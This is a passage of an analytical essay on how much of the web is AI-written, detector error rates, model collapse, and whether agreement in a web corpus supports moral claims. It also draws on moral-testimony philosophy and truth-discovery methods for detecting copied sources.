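Researchers estimate the amount of machine-written text with AI detectors, programs that look for wording typical of language models. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a detector to score 490,000 English pages from 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

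The higher figure covers only pages that carry a publication date. The Pew Research Center, which published the analysis, found such dates on 10–15% of pages in each snapshot, and those pages aren't a random sample. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than shops do.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at 35%, for English-language sites newly published by mid-2025. Their team, from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive, sampled the earliest archived version of each page. The match with Pew's figure may not be independent confirmation, because both teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram, which may share errors. The two figures also describe different collections of pages.

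Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports that the marketing firm Graphite ran another company's detector on 65,000 articles and found roughly equal numbers of AI-generated and human-written ones since late 2024. Graphite counted only articles, and classed one as AI-generated if the detector attributed half or less of it to a person. It also found that people had written 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search. The text a chatbot finds by searching the web may therefore include a smaller share of machine writing than a crawl used for training.

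The largest study is by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, who sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for detector error. They estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages entirely in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. Both Pew's figures and theirs differ greatly between types of web address:

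| Address | Pew, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. Machine text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes large platforms and institutions, and on 27.5% in the least central, which includes small businesses and personal sites. Many of these pages, such as those of a Louisville dog-walking service, have no moral content. But people without a newspaper column or university post publish their opinions on personal sites, so their writing may be especially hard to separate from a model's.

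### What detectors get wrong

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some machine-written pages and flags some that people wrote. If a is the true share of machine-written pages, S the share of them that the detector catches, and F the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags, then:

flagged share = aS + (1 − a)F

Solving for the true share gives:

a = (flagged share − F)/(S − F)

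Visokay and colleagues estimated their main detector's false positive rate by running it on snapshots from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, and counting every flag as a mistake. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Its mistakes clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates sometimes triggered it.

S, the share of texts with any AI involvement that the detector catches, is harder to measure because nobody has a reliable list of the web pages that models wrote. On English test collections that the detector had not trained on, S ranged from 66% to 100%. If a detector flags 27% of English pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones, the true share of pages with AI involvement is 37% if S is 66%, but 24% if S is 100%. In other languages, the detector caught only 36% of machine-written test texts, most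 of them from older models.

Pew's figure is 10% and Visokay and colleagues' is 32.8%, although both teams used the same open detector. Pew reported the flagged share without this correction, which probably explains part of the gap. Pew flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it apparently set a stricter threshold. Missed pages alone would explain the gap only if Pew missed more than 70% of machine-written pages. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, while Pew may have diluted some scores by including menus and other standard text.

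A detector can give a useful estimate for the whole web and still be unreliable on individual pages. About 6% of pages on university sites contain machine text. If the English error rates above applied there, almost half the pages the detector flagged would be human-written, and a developer who deleted every flagged page would lose them.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Pew compared its open detector with Pangram's commercial one, and they agreed on 96% of pages, but because both flag few pages, they would have agreed on about 90% by chance. Visokay and colleagues left a commercial Pangram detector out of their estimate because its errors overlapped too much with those of the open one. In one test, it missed 36% of the machine-written texts that the open detector missed but only 4% of those the open detector caught, so the two could not be counted as independent.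 They instead used a second detector that works on a different principle, and its mistakes on human text were almost unrelated to the open detector's.

### Edited and generated text

"AI-written" can describe a page that nobody read before it was published, or an essay whose author asked a model to correct the grammar. The main figures from Pew and from Visokay and colleagues combine the two. The choice of detector also affects which texts count as AI-written. Visokay and colleagues tested 258 texts that people had written with a model's help, in which the model typically supplied 77% of the words. Their main detector flagged 94% of these texts and their other detector 34%.

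Counting sources requires knowing who supplied the judgment in each text. A woman who describes caring for her father and has a model tidy her prose is still the source of what she learned, whereas a site owner who requests "an article on caring for parents" may have contributed only the subject. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) suggests that this difference is visible across many texts. In its experiment, argumentative essays on the same topic were less varied when the AI did most of the writing than when people wrote alone or took the lead.

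Dolezal and colleagues looked for a similar loss of variety across the web. They used embeddings to compare the meanings of pages, and found that pages with machine text were 33% more similar to one another than pages without it. Pages as a whole were also more alike in months with more machine text. But the average cosine similarity was only 0.07 for pages with machine text and 0.05 for the rest, so most pairs were about unrelated subjects. The difference could arise because people use models to write about a narrower range of subjects, so it doesn't show that opinions on any one subject have converged.

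For news, by contrast, *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that machine imitations can make a collection of articles more varied in meaning. The imitations can also omit source information, which makes independent sources harder to count because varied articles with no attribution look more independent than they are.

The change in tone may matter more for moral text. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written pages had a sentiment score 107% higher than other pages. They found no significant link between the amount of machine text and factual errors or uniform style, although most Americans they surveyed expected both. If models also soften condemnation, a corpus could contain less blame even though people had not become more forgiving. Nobody has shown this, and the sentiment score measures cheerful wording,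 not moral approval.

### What a model's moral statement adds

Suppose a model writes that adult children owe their parents nothing, and a website publishes it. Should the page count as another source?

A web corpus that contains the model's pages usually also contains much of the text the model learned from, so the model's verdict adds little. The best argument for counting the verdict compares the model to Dawn, whose poll of her friends was more reliable than any one of them. But Dawn's verdict also adds little for someone who has already seen her friends' answers. Asking a second model adds less than it seems to, because developers train on overlapping crawls.

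A model may do more than tally the opinions in its training text. It may identify a conflict between two common principles, or produce an argument that appears nowhere in that text. A good argument supports its conclusion, but readers can judge it for themselves, and publishing it on 200 pages doesn't make it any better. Treating the model's endorsement as further evidence would require showing that, given the same training text, the model is more likely to endorse a moral claim when the claim is true. That is very hard to show without an agreed set of correct answers to moral questions.

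Publication may still be weak evidence that the site's owner agrees with the page. Suppose 90% of site owners who agree with such a page would publish it, but so would 60% of those who disagree, because they haven't read it or only want visitors. Publication then multiplies the odds that the owner agrees by 1.5, raising a 50% probability to 60%. If one owner runs all 200 sites, together they are evidence of only one person's view.

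Text is much stronger evidence of what people think when they put their names to a demand. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that petitions became modestly more positive in tone after a platform added an AI writing tool. Someone who starts a petition to save a hospital presumably wants to save it, whoever drafted the text. Each petition can therefore count as one person's view in a tally of opinion, even if the reasons came from the model.

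Pages generated by one model should count as at most one source when the aim is to work out which answer is right. They can count for more when the aim is to estimate what people think, depending on how many people chose to publish them and why.

### The 200 machine-written pages

In the invented example about elderly parents, "no" was still at 56% after the software removed duplicate passages, and fell to 30% only when the 200 machine-written pages were counted as one source. The table shows the results between these extremes, where each machine-written page counts as a fraction of a separately written passage.

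| Weight of each machine page | "No" total | "Yes" total | Share for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 count as one source | 105 | 243 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 124 | 243 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 154 | 243 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 204 | 243 | 46% |
| 1 | 304 | 243 | 56% |

"No" regains the lead only if each page counts for more than about 0.7. That weight would be far too high if the pages were bulk output, but reasonable if most of them began as people's own drafts. If 139 of the 200 authors had reached their own view and used the model only as an editor, "no" would lead by 244 to 243. A detector that puts edited and generated pages in the same category can't show which answer has the real majority.

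Deleting the pages a detector flags would change the result too. With a detector that catches 72.5% of machine pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, about 55 machine pages would remain and "no" would have 40%. But suppose everyone who wrote "yes" came from an immigrant family and had bilingual pages, and the detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of those pages. About 174 "yes" passages would remain, and "no" would rise to 47% because more of the "yes" passages had been deleted.

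### When models train on model text

Machine-written pages enter later crawls, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. Quality filters that favor text that resembles chatbot conversations may increase this effect.

In an early study, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on encyclopedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first, and the output later became nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in each round of training.

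Sampling alone can remove rare views. If one passage in 1,000 defends an unusual position and a model reproduces that rate perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its next 1,000 passages will defend it. In that case, a successor trained only on those passages can't recover the position from them.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away all their human text. When they added each model's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, performance no longer deteriorated with every generation. In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that the most catastrophic predictions of model collapse depend on unrealistic assumptions about discarding data.

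Keeping the old text helps preserve disagreement, measured here as the chance that two randomly chosen passages give different answers to a yes-or-no question. If each generation is replaced by n new passages, drawn at random in proportion to the answers in the last, the expected disagreement is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each time. With n = 100, only 37% of the original disagreement remains after 100 generations. If each batch is instead added to the earlier text, it changes the growing pool less than the batch before, and the expected loss stays below 1% however many batches are added.

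This protects opinions from random loss, but not from a model that consistently favours the majority. Russo and colleagues' comparison with Reddit users suggests that models can be much more one-sided than people on divisive questions. Suppose 60% of human passages say "no", and a model squares the odds in its training data, turning 1.5 to 1 into 2.25 to 1. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the share for "no" rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%.

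| Training text in each generation | Share for "no" in the mix |
|---|---|
| Human text only | 60% |
| Three-quarters human text | settles at 64% |
| Half human text | settles at 75% |
| Original human text plus nine equal batches of model text | 84% after the ninth batch |

Keeping a fixed share of human text stops the imbalance between opinions from growing indefinitely but doesn't remove it. Adding model text to the old human text doesn't stop the growth, because the human share keeps falling. A model in the last row might still write fluently and pass the usual tests, so a finding that performance has not collapsed is weak evidence that minority opinions have been preserved.

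The assumption that models square the odds is invented, and real developers filter text, mix outputs from many models and retrain them after pretraining. Dolezal and colleagues call it an open question whether the damage seen when a model learns from its own lineage also occurs among many different models. Different models might correct each other's mistakes, but only to the extent that their biases differ.

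*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) examines a wider loop, in which people also absorb views from models and repeat them in text that later models learn from. Diversity fell in the paper's simulations, and Qiu and colleagues also found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of real ChatGPT conversations after new versions of the underlying model appeared. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a change in who used the service or what they used it for could produce the same pattern. If such a loop operates, removing machine-written pages would not break it, because people would still sincerely repeat some of the model's opinions in their own writing.

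## What these defects do to the case for trusting the corpus

A reader may know about all these defects and still have no idea which of them lie behind the agreement on a particular question. That ignorance is enough for an argument against relying on the agreement:

1. Agreement among passages supports a moral claim only as far as their sources are independent.
2. The corpus does not record how its sources depend on one another.
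3. Readers have no other way to find out.
4. Readers therefore do not know how strongly the agreement supports the claim.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because someone who checks an essay before reposting it can add a little support. But to count that support, a reader would have to know who had checked what, and the corpus doesn't record that either.

The third premise is easier to attack, since software finds a great deal of word-for-word copying. In the invented example about elderly parents, the software would show that the 1,000 passages came from at most about 547 sources. The true number could be much lower, because the remaining writers might share a teacher, a scripture or a language model.

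The argument removes the support that the evidence gave the moral claim, without showing that the claim is false. Philosophers call information that does this an undercutting defeater. John Pollock's standard example is an object that looks red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes the reason to think it is red, but it may still be red.

Someone who learns that 400 "no" passages derive from four essays loses most of the support those passages seemed to give, but gains no evidence against that answer. In the example, the majority changed from "no" to "yes" when only separate origins counted because 240 people had written "yes" separately, not because the copying was evidence for "yes".

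The argument applies equally to views that nearly everyone now accepts. Many copied passages condemn slavery, but their number adds little to the case against it. The harm slavery does to enslaved people is still a reason to condemn it.

### What a listener can learn from Danny

Pilditch and colleagues end their paper with a harder version of the storm example. The listener never meets Alex or Jessie and hears only the forecast of a third friend, Danny, who has heard both of theirs. Danny announces a storm 70% of the time if both friends predict one, 50% if they disagree, and 30% if neither does.

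A listener who heard Alex and Jessie directly would be 82% confident of a storm if they had seen separate weather reports, and 76% if they had seen the same one. After hearing Danny, she should be 57% confident in either case. Pilditch and colleagues say this follows simply from giving Danny the same rule in both cases, but that isn't quite right. It follows from these particular numbers. Each friend who predicts a storm raises the chance that Danny announces one by 20 points, whatever the other friend says, so only the friends' individual accuracy matters. Other rules give different results:

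| When Danny announces a storm | Separate reports | Same report |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 50% or 30% of the time, as above | 57% | 57% |
| Only if both friends predict one | 82% | 76% |
| If at least one friend predicts one | 63% | 64% |

Under the last rule, Danny's announcement is slightly stronger evidence if his friends saw the same report. The listener therefore needs to know both Danny's rule and what his friends saw. His announcement hardly helps her find out. Suppose she knows that he follows the second rule, and thinks his friends are equally likely to have seen the same report or two different ones. Hearing him announce a storm raises the chance that they saw the same report from 50% to only 55%.

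Danny may not be able to make the correction for her, because he may not know what his friends saw either. Pilditch and colleagues add that the percentages in such a model describe what Danny does, not what he ought to do. To correct them, someone would already have to know how much his friends' forecasts depend on each other, which the model was supposed to help work out.

More detail would make it easier to tell when several reports describe the same event. A listener can tell that there was one sighting if Sue, Janice and Steve each report that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10pm, but not if each says only that "someone saw a bear".

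### How far a model resembles Danny

A language model that has learned only how often each answer occurs would output "no" to the question about elderly parents 70% of the time. The figure would be the same whether 700 people had separately written "no" and 300 "yes", or 105 separate origins supported "no" and 243 supported "yes". Since opposite majorities of sources can produce the same output, nobody can tell from the output alone how many sources supported each answer.

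In some ways a model is a worse intermediary than Danny. He could name his friends if the listener asked, but when a chatbot names sources, it is generating new text that may not reflect what influenced it. Naphade found that one model usually failed to identify the most influential page even among those in its prompt. Developers are intermediaries too, because they filter the corpus, repeat parts of it and then adjust the model's answers. And when models train on text by earlier models, the route from source to listener can loop. Pilditch and colleagues note that the standard networks for calculating dependence don't allow loops.

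In other ways a model is better than Danny in the example. He can only announce a storm or not, whereas a model can describe a disagreement and give each side's reasons. Researchers can also search the training text of an open model, which is rather like going back to Alex and Jessie. But searching won't show where a passage came from if the corpus didn't record it.

### Taking an unknown speaker's word

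A reader might ignore how many passages agree and believe a single passage because its author said so. What the reader loses by not knowing who the author is depends on what justifies believing someone's testimony.

Reductionists, who think a hearer needs independent reasons to trust a speaker, come in two kinds. Local reductionists require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hearer can trust a friend who says he has a new puppy because she has visited after his earlier announcements of new pets and seen the animals. A reader of an anonymous passage about filial duty has no such record to rely on. Global reductionists require only reasons to think that testimony is generally reliable. The usual objection is that people are far more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics, so a general rate is weak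 evidence of reliability on any one subject. Nobody has a separate rate for moral claims on the web.

Non-reductionism seems to give more support for trusting the corpus, because it allows a hearer to believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel, for example, seems entitled to believe the answer. Perhaps a quarter of web pages now contain machine-written text, and some of the rest come from paid campaigns. That alone may not be enough reason to deny an anonymous page the same trust, since the traveller also knows that some strangers lie. But some non-reductionists add that hearers must watch for signs of unreliability. The traveller can notice that the stranger is drunk or is giving implausible directions, whereas by the time a passage reaches a model, software has usually removed the layout and often everything else that might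 have aroused suspicion.

On hybrid views, the hearer needs only weak reasons for trust, provided the speaker is in fact reliable. Such a view could justify believing a thoughtful woman's page about caring for her father, even if the reader knows little about her. It gives less support for trusting a model's answer, which mixes her page with thousands of others, most of them by people who may be much less reliable.

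### The dispute over moral testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether an adult should settle a moral question on another person's word, even if the speaker is known and reliable. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) concentrates on pure moral testimony, a verdict without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals". She accepts that such testimony might pass on knowledge, but objects that it doesn't usually pass on moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why breaking a promise was wrong can follow an explanation, put it in her own words, and reach the right verdict about a similar promise. People acquire these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim.

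Hills thinks understanding matters partly because morally worthy action means doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who does it only because somebody told him it was right. In her view his action is right but not morally worthy, because although he may mean well, he isn't responding to what makes it right.

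A pessimist of this kind can still sometimes take a moral view on trust. *Moral testimony pessimism* (2014) distinguishes the claim that relying on testimony is bad in some respect from the claim that it is bad overall. Hills also makes exceptions for people whose own judgment would fail. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but often can't recognise it. Jones argues that he should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why.

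*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that Peter is much more typical than pessimists suppose. In one example, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding that their parents will help pay for. They decide to ask a friend whether it would be fair to request a larger share from Tom's parents, who are richer. The friend has no money at stake, so her judgment may well be better than theirs. Further reflection could just give them more opportunities to persuade themselves of the answer that suits them. Sliwa also compares recognising unfairness to reading an X-ray, which people do better with experience. A doctor can reasonably trust a more experienced colleague, and Sliwa sees no reason to treat moral advice differently.

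Pessimists about moral deference often use examples that make it look absurd, such as a man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. Sliwa replies that his ignorance is what is disturbing, and that phoning the friend is the best thing he can do given that ignorance. When someone becomes a vegetarian on a friend's word, Sliwa attributes the problem to the controversy over eating meat, since an equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. Similarly, the owner of a disputed Monet can't settle whether it is authentic by picking one expert.

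Sliwa also answers Sarah McGrath's point about the lack of an independent check on moral expertise by arguing that people have no such check on themselves either, so this can't be a reason to prefer their own judgment. Sliwa adds that people can test someone's eyesight or mathematics only by relying on their own or another person's, yet they accept testimony about both. This seems a good answer when the adviser is a friend whose past judgments have been sensible.

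Sliwa's case for trusting moral advice is persuasive, but it gives little support for trusting a web corpus. Her reasons for trusting an adviser are that the adviser has no stake in the question, has relevant experience, or has judged well before. These are facts about a particular person, and the corpus usually omits them. Her argument supports relying on a corpus mainly for very basic moral questions, where someone with badly distorted judgment would do better to trust almost anybody else than their own judgment.

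Some optimists make larger claims for testimony. McGrath (2023) holds that people can gain full moral knowledge through their natural tendency to adopt the beliefs of those around them. Erich Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, defends taking seriously the idea that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. He points out that mathematics has child prodigies but ethics apparently has none, as one would expect if people had to learn morality from others. But ethics would also lack prodigies if moral judgment took years of experience.

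If children can gain moral knowledge by absorbing what surrounds them, perhaps a model's users can too. But people can absorb mistakes equally well, as many children of slaveholders did. *Moral testimony only goes so far* (2019) accepts that moral testimony can provide knowledge, and infers that it can also provide justified false beliefs. Jones discusses another worry, which he calls justification laundering. Someone who makes a claim without justification, and later hears it from another person, would seem to gain a justification for it. Models that learn from pages written by earlier models could do something similar on a very large scale.

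### What a balanced corpus would leave unsolved

If a corpus had no copies, machine-written pages or paid campaigns, and contained one passage on each moral question from every living adult, each of whom had judged independently, copying and skew would no longer be objections. Hills's objection would remain, because a person who adopted the majority's verdict without reasons would understand no more than one who adopted a blogger's.

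McGrath's worry would also remain in a form that Sliwa's answer doesn't resolve. With five billion independent voices, even a 51% majority would almost certainly be right if people were slightly better than chance on the question and almost certainly wrong if they were slightly worse, and nobody has an answer key to tell which is the case.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains people's unease about moral deference as unease about deferring to an equal. That explanation fits a balanced corpus, since its average author would be no wiser than its average reader. A billion equals might still know better than one reader, but that depends on their judging independently and being right more often than wrong.

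### Arguments and verdicts

One reply to the undermining argument is that copying a good argument doesn't make it worse. If an essay shows that adult children can't owe a debt for care they never requested, reprinting it 100 times doesn't weaken its reasoning. The number of sources matters only if the reader is counting how many support each verdict.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) makes the same distinction using a friend's advice about a bicycle. A buyer might simply trust a friend who tells her not to get an expensive mountain bike. Or the friend might remind her that the bike is only for a flat, paved commute, and she can then see for herself that the friend is right. Reasons like this can change someone's mind even if she has no grounds to trust the person giving them.

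The reply succeeds, but for a different use of the corpus, as a library in which one copy of each argument is enough and popularity is irrelevant. Skew still matters for this use, because readers can't assess an objection that the library leaves out. Many arguments also rest on factual claims, such as claims about how elderly people fare without family support, and these need reliable sources. And much moral text consists of verdicts without arguments.

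It is also unclear how often people use a model's reasons. Landes and colleagues gave participants advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In their first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the same machine-written advice was equally persuasive whether it was labelled as coming from a human or a machine. In the second, whether a chatbot had earlier given sensible or irrelevant advice had no detectable effect on how persuasive it was later. In the third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive.

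Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge a model's answers one at a time and defer to those that seem good enough. Another possibility is that participants who received a bare verdict thought of reasons for it themselves, which would be easy in such familiar dilemmas. Either way, adding good reasons to a model's answer doesn't guarantee that users will rely on them.

### When the dependence is only partial

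A second reply, which is correct, is that dependence usually weakens support without removing it. The undermining argument would therefore go too far if it concluded that agreement in a corpus is worthless. Pilditch and colleagues criticise a rule from the study of argumentation under which several independent witnesses are worth only as much as the best of them. Under that rule, adding thousands of slightly less reliable witnesses to a single witness would not improve the evidence.

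But a reader who doesn't know how dependent the sources are can't just assume a level of dependence halfway between the extremes. Suppose ten passages all endorse a claim that starts at even odds, and each independent source is right five times in six.

| Chance that all ten passages have one source | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8 million to 1 |
| 10% | 14 to 1 |
| 50% | 6 to 1 |
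| 100% | 5 to 1 |

A 10% chance of a single source removes nearly all the extra support. If the claim were false, ten independent people would almost never all endorse it, but one author with nine copiers would produce the same ten passages one time in six. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence unless the reader can all but rule out a common source. The table omits intermediate cases, such as three sources with several copies each, whose odds would fall in between. Agreement is still some evidence, but usually much weaker than the number of passages suggests.

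### Counting people fairly

The last reply is that a model serving many people should reflect their views fairly, whether or not those views are correct. Someone who makes this reply gives up the claim that agreement shows what is right. The first premise of the undermining argument then no longer matters, because a fair count includes everyone who holds a view, wherever they got it.

On this view, copying and skew are a problem because they give people unequal voices. If a company made all the copies in the invented example, the four people who wrote the copied "no" essays would together account for 40% of the passages, the 340 people who wrote separately for 34%, and a language model for another 20%. If 400 people had instead each reposted an essay because they agreed with it, the same passages would give each of them a fair share.

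Skew has a similar effect on whole communities. In the earlier example of two communities with equal numbers of adults, the model trained on pages from one 40 times as often as on pages from the other. This would be unfair even if the favoured community were right about everything, because the complaint is about how much say people have.

The number of copies of a text depends partly on who can pay for websites and how often a crawler visits them. This weakens the possible defence that people who write more tend to care more, and that a fair process may give some weight to strength of feeling. Silence on the web is also not much like abstaining in an election, because a farmer without an internet connection never had an opportunity to contribute comparable to a voter's opportunity to vote.

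Even if the corpus represented everyone equally, that wouldn't settle what the model should tell people. If 60% of adults answer "no" to a moral question and 40% answer "yes", a model that always answers "no" leaves out the minority's view. A model that answers in proportion tells some users "no" and others "yes" when they ask the same question. Reporting the split represents both groups, but a user who wanted to know what she owes her father still has to decide for herself.

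## Reweighting sources, adding text and recording provenance

Deduplication reduces the number of copies in a corpus, but every remaining passage still counts equally. Developers can also give some sources or groups more weight than others, or add text from people the crawl missed. Both require some knowledge of where passages came from. Researchers who merge conflicting databases faced this problem long before chatbots existed, and they found that shared mistakes often reveal copying between sources.

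### Inferring copying from shared errors

In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) consider five websites that list the employers of five database researchers. The first site is right about everyone. The third is wrong about three of the five, the fourth copies the third, and the fifth copies it too but adds mistakes. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers, because the third site's errors each receive three votes.

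The first two sites also agree with each other about three researchers, so agreement alone doesn't identify the copiers. But a question like this has one true answer and many false ones, so two carefully compiled sites will often both give the true answer and will seldom give the same false one by chance.

Let ε be the probability that an independent source gets an answer wrong, n the number of equally likely wrong answers, and c the probability that a copier copies a given answer instead of finding its own. Two independent sources both give the true answer with probability (1 − ε)², and the same false answer with probability ε²/n. If one copies the other, these probabilities rise to c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² and cε + (1 − c)ε²/n. Dividing the second pair by the first shows how much each shared answer multiplies the odds of copying:

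c/(1 − ε) + 1 − c, if the shared answer is true

cn/ε + 1 − c, if it is false

Each answer on which the two sources differ multiplies the odds of copying by 1 − c. With ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 10, a shared truth multiplies the odds by 1.2, a shared mistake multiplies them by 40, and a disagreement divides them by five.

The method then counts the votes for each answer one source at a time. The first source gets a full vote. Each later source gets a vote equal to the probability that it reached the answer independently of the sources already counted. If three sites are certainly linked and c is 0.8, their votes are 1, 0.2 and 0.04. These total 1.24, less than the 2 votes that two independent sites would have. Copiers keep a small vote because they may have found some answers for themselves.

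The software needs the true answers to recognise mistakes, but it also needs to identify the copiers to find the true answers. It therefore starts with a guess, recalculates both, and repeats until the answers settle. In the example, it first gives an 87% probability that the two accurate sites are linked. This falls to 18% in the next round, while the probabilities for the real copiers stay at 97% or more. A version that also estimates each site's accuracy gets all five employers right. In a later worked example in *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) put the probability that the two accurate sites are independent at 92%.

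The method also worked on real listings from 877 online bookstores. The best version found the right authors for 89 of 100 test books, compared with 71 for a majority vote. Being widely copied was a poor sign of accuracy, since a vote among the ten stores that appeared to have more than ten copiers each was right only 58% of the time.

Dong and colleagues also simulated attackers who wanted to plant a false answer among 25 ordinary sources. When the attackers copied everything from one unreliable source, even 1,000 of them failed to change a single answer. When they filled in half their other answers at random, they looked independent, and six were enough to plant the false answer. Four were enough if they filled in only a fifth of their other answers at random and copied the rest from a source that was right about everything except the planted answer. An organiser who understood the method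 could therefore defeat it with only a few attackers, at least for one claim at a time.

*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) provides some support from another kind of data, flight information. It found that a method of this family had the highest precision on that data, but that detecting copies took a lot of computing time, and it left open how to do this for the whole web. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that detecting copies by their mistakes fails when people copy from a good source, because the copies contain few mistakes.

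### Errors in manuscripts

Editors of ancient texts had worked out the same principle by the nineteenth century. Few classical works survive in the author's own hand, so editors compare later copies to determine which descend from which. Paolo Chiesa explains the method in a chapter of Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). Manuscripts that share a mistake probably inherited it from one earlier copy, whereas a shared correct reading may have reached them from the original by separate routes.

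His example is Seneca's satire on the emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts. Two of them have the senseless "actibus" where Seneca wrote "ac talibus", so they must descend from a lost copy that contained this error. When they agree against the third, an editor counts one witness on each side. All three have a word for "fame" where Seneca named a low kind of farce, so their common ancestor already contained that mistake. A reading can therefore be wrong even when all the manuscripts agree, and editors can detect this error only because they know something about Roman theatre.

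Only some mistakes are useful for this. According to *Error, indicative or significant*, an entry in a reference work on the method, a useful mistake is one that two scribes are unlikely to make independently and that a later scribe would find hard to correct. Deciding which mistakes qualify still takes expert judgment.

A scribe who compared two manuscripts could use each to correct the other. The resulting text might have no obvious errors and look like the best witness to the original, even though it is entirely derivative. Moral writers do something similar whenever they read several authors and combine what they find convincing.

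### Why this transfers only partly to morals

Moral essays contain many mistakes that people can recognise whatever their moral views, such as misquoted verses and invented statistics, and rare mistakes that two essays share can suggest copying. If two essays on filial duty cite the same wrong chapter of Leviticus and misspell the same philosopher's name, one probably borrowed from the other, or both from a third. Some mistakes are too common to link any two essays. For example, many websites credit Edmund Burke with the remark that evil triumphs when good men do nothing, although nobody has found it in his writings.

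Moral verdicts are different, because people who disagree about them also disagree about which ones are mistakes. A yes-or-no question also has only one wrong answer, while Dong and colleagues assume several. With one wrong answer (n = 1) and the other figures unchanged, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 4.2 and a shared truth by 1.2.

Suppose two writers agree on ten moral questions. An analyst who thinks they are right about all ten will multiply the odds of copying by about 6, while one who thinks they are wrong about all ten will multiply those odds by about 1.7 million. Each analyst would mostly discount the people they disagree with. If writers are wrong half the time, each shared answer multiplies the odds by 1.8 whether it is right or wrong, which removes the difference the method depends on.

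Shared moral mistakes can also arise without copying, as they did among slaveholders who had never read one another. The manuscript method is also harder to apply when an author revised a work, because two conflicting readings may then both be the author's own. Similarly, some moral questions may have more than one acceptable answer.

A safer method would be to use shared mistakes of wording and fact to find borrowed passages, then discount the moral claims in those passages. Shared features that are unusual but not mistaken, such as the same odd analogy in the same place, could help too. This would catch some borrowing that survives rewording, but it would not correct for agreement between writers that comes from a shared upbringing.

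### When discounting removes the right answer

One of the three database researchers has since tested similar methods on AI systems. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) used 13 question-answering agents built on five base models. Six agents shared a weak model and were right 43–49% of the time on a general-knowledge test. Four shared a stronger one and were right 76–83% of the time. A majority vote was right on 62% of questions. A standard method that estimates reliability from agreement did worse, at 50%, because it treated the six weak agents as the most reliable. Counting each family of agents as roughly one vote raised accuracy to 72%.

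She also tested the older idea of looking for shared errors by adding invented agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Once they formed a majority, their answer looked true, so they appeared to share no errors and were not discounted. Accuracy fell to about 46%, but it stayed at about 86% when the software knew which agents shared a base model. This is good evidence for recording origins instead of inferring them, particularly if the copied view may already be the majority view.

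But discounting can also remove votes for the right answer. When Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the strongest agent, the majority vote went from 61% to 81% correct, while the discounted vote stayed at 71–72%. The copies added no new knowledge, but they helped because they happened to give the best agent more votes. Weighting the agents by their accuracy, if it were known, could have done the same without the copies.

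Across many smaller groups of agents, discounting usually helped on the general-knowledge test when the largest family was not the most accurate and hurt when it was. Berti-Equille tried two statistics for telling these cases apart without known answers, and neither worked. With just 20 known answers, picking the best agent beat every method of combining agents on three of the four tests. On disputed moral questions, nobody has 20 answers that everyone accepts. Discounting a tradition whose members learned from one another is still correct if the aim is to count independent support, but it could make the verdict less accurate if that tradition is the wisest.

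### Giving each group its share

Group weights are instead used to estimate what a population thinks. Survey researchers multiply each person's answer by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Researchers can weight sources the same way.

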